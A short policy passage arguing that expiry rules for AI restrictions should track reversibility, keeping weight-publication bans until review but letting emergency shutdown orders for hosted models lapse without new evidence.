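What happens when a commitment expires should depend on which mistake is easier to correct. A developer that holds back weights for six months too long can still publish them, but it cannot recall weights it published too soon. A temporary ban on publishing a highly dangerous model could therefore continue until a review finds the ban is no longer needed, with a right of appeal to a court. But the government can shut down a hosted model again if the danger returns, so an emergency shutdown order should lapse after a few weeks unless officials produce new evidence.
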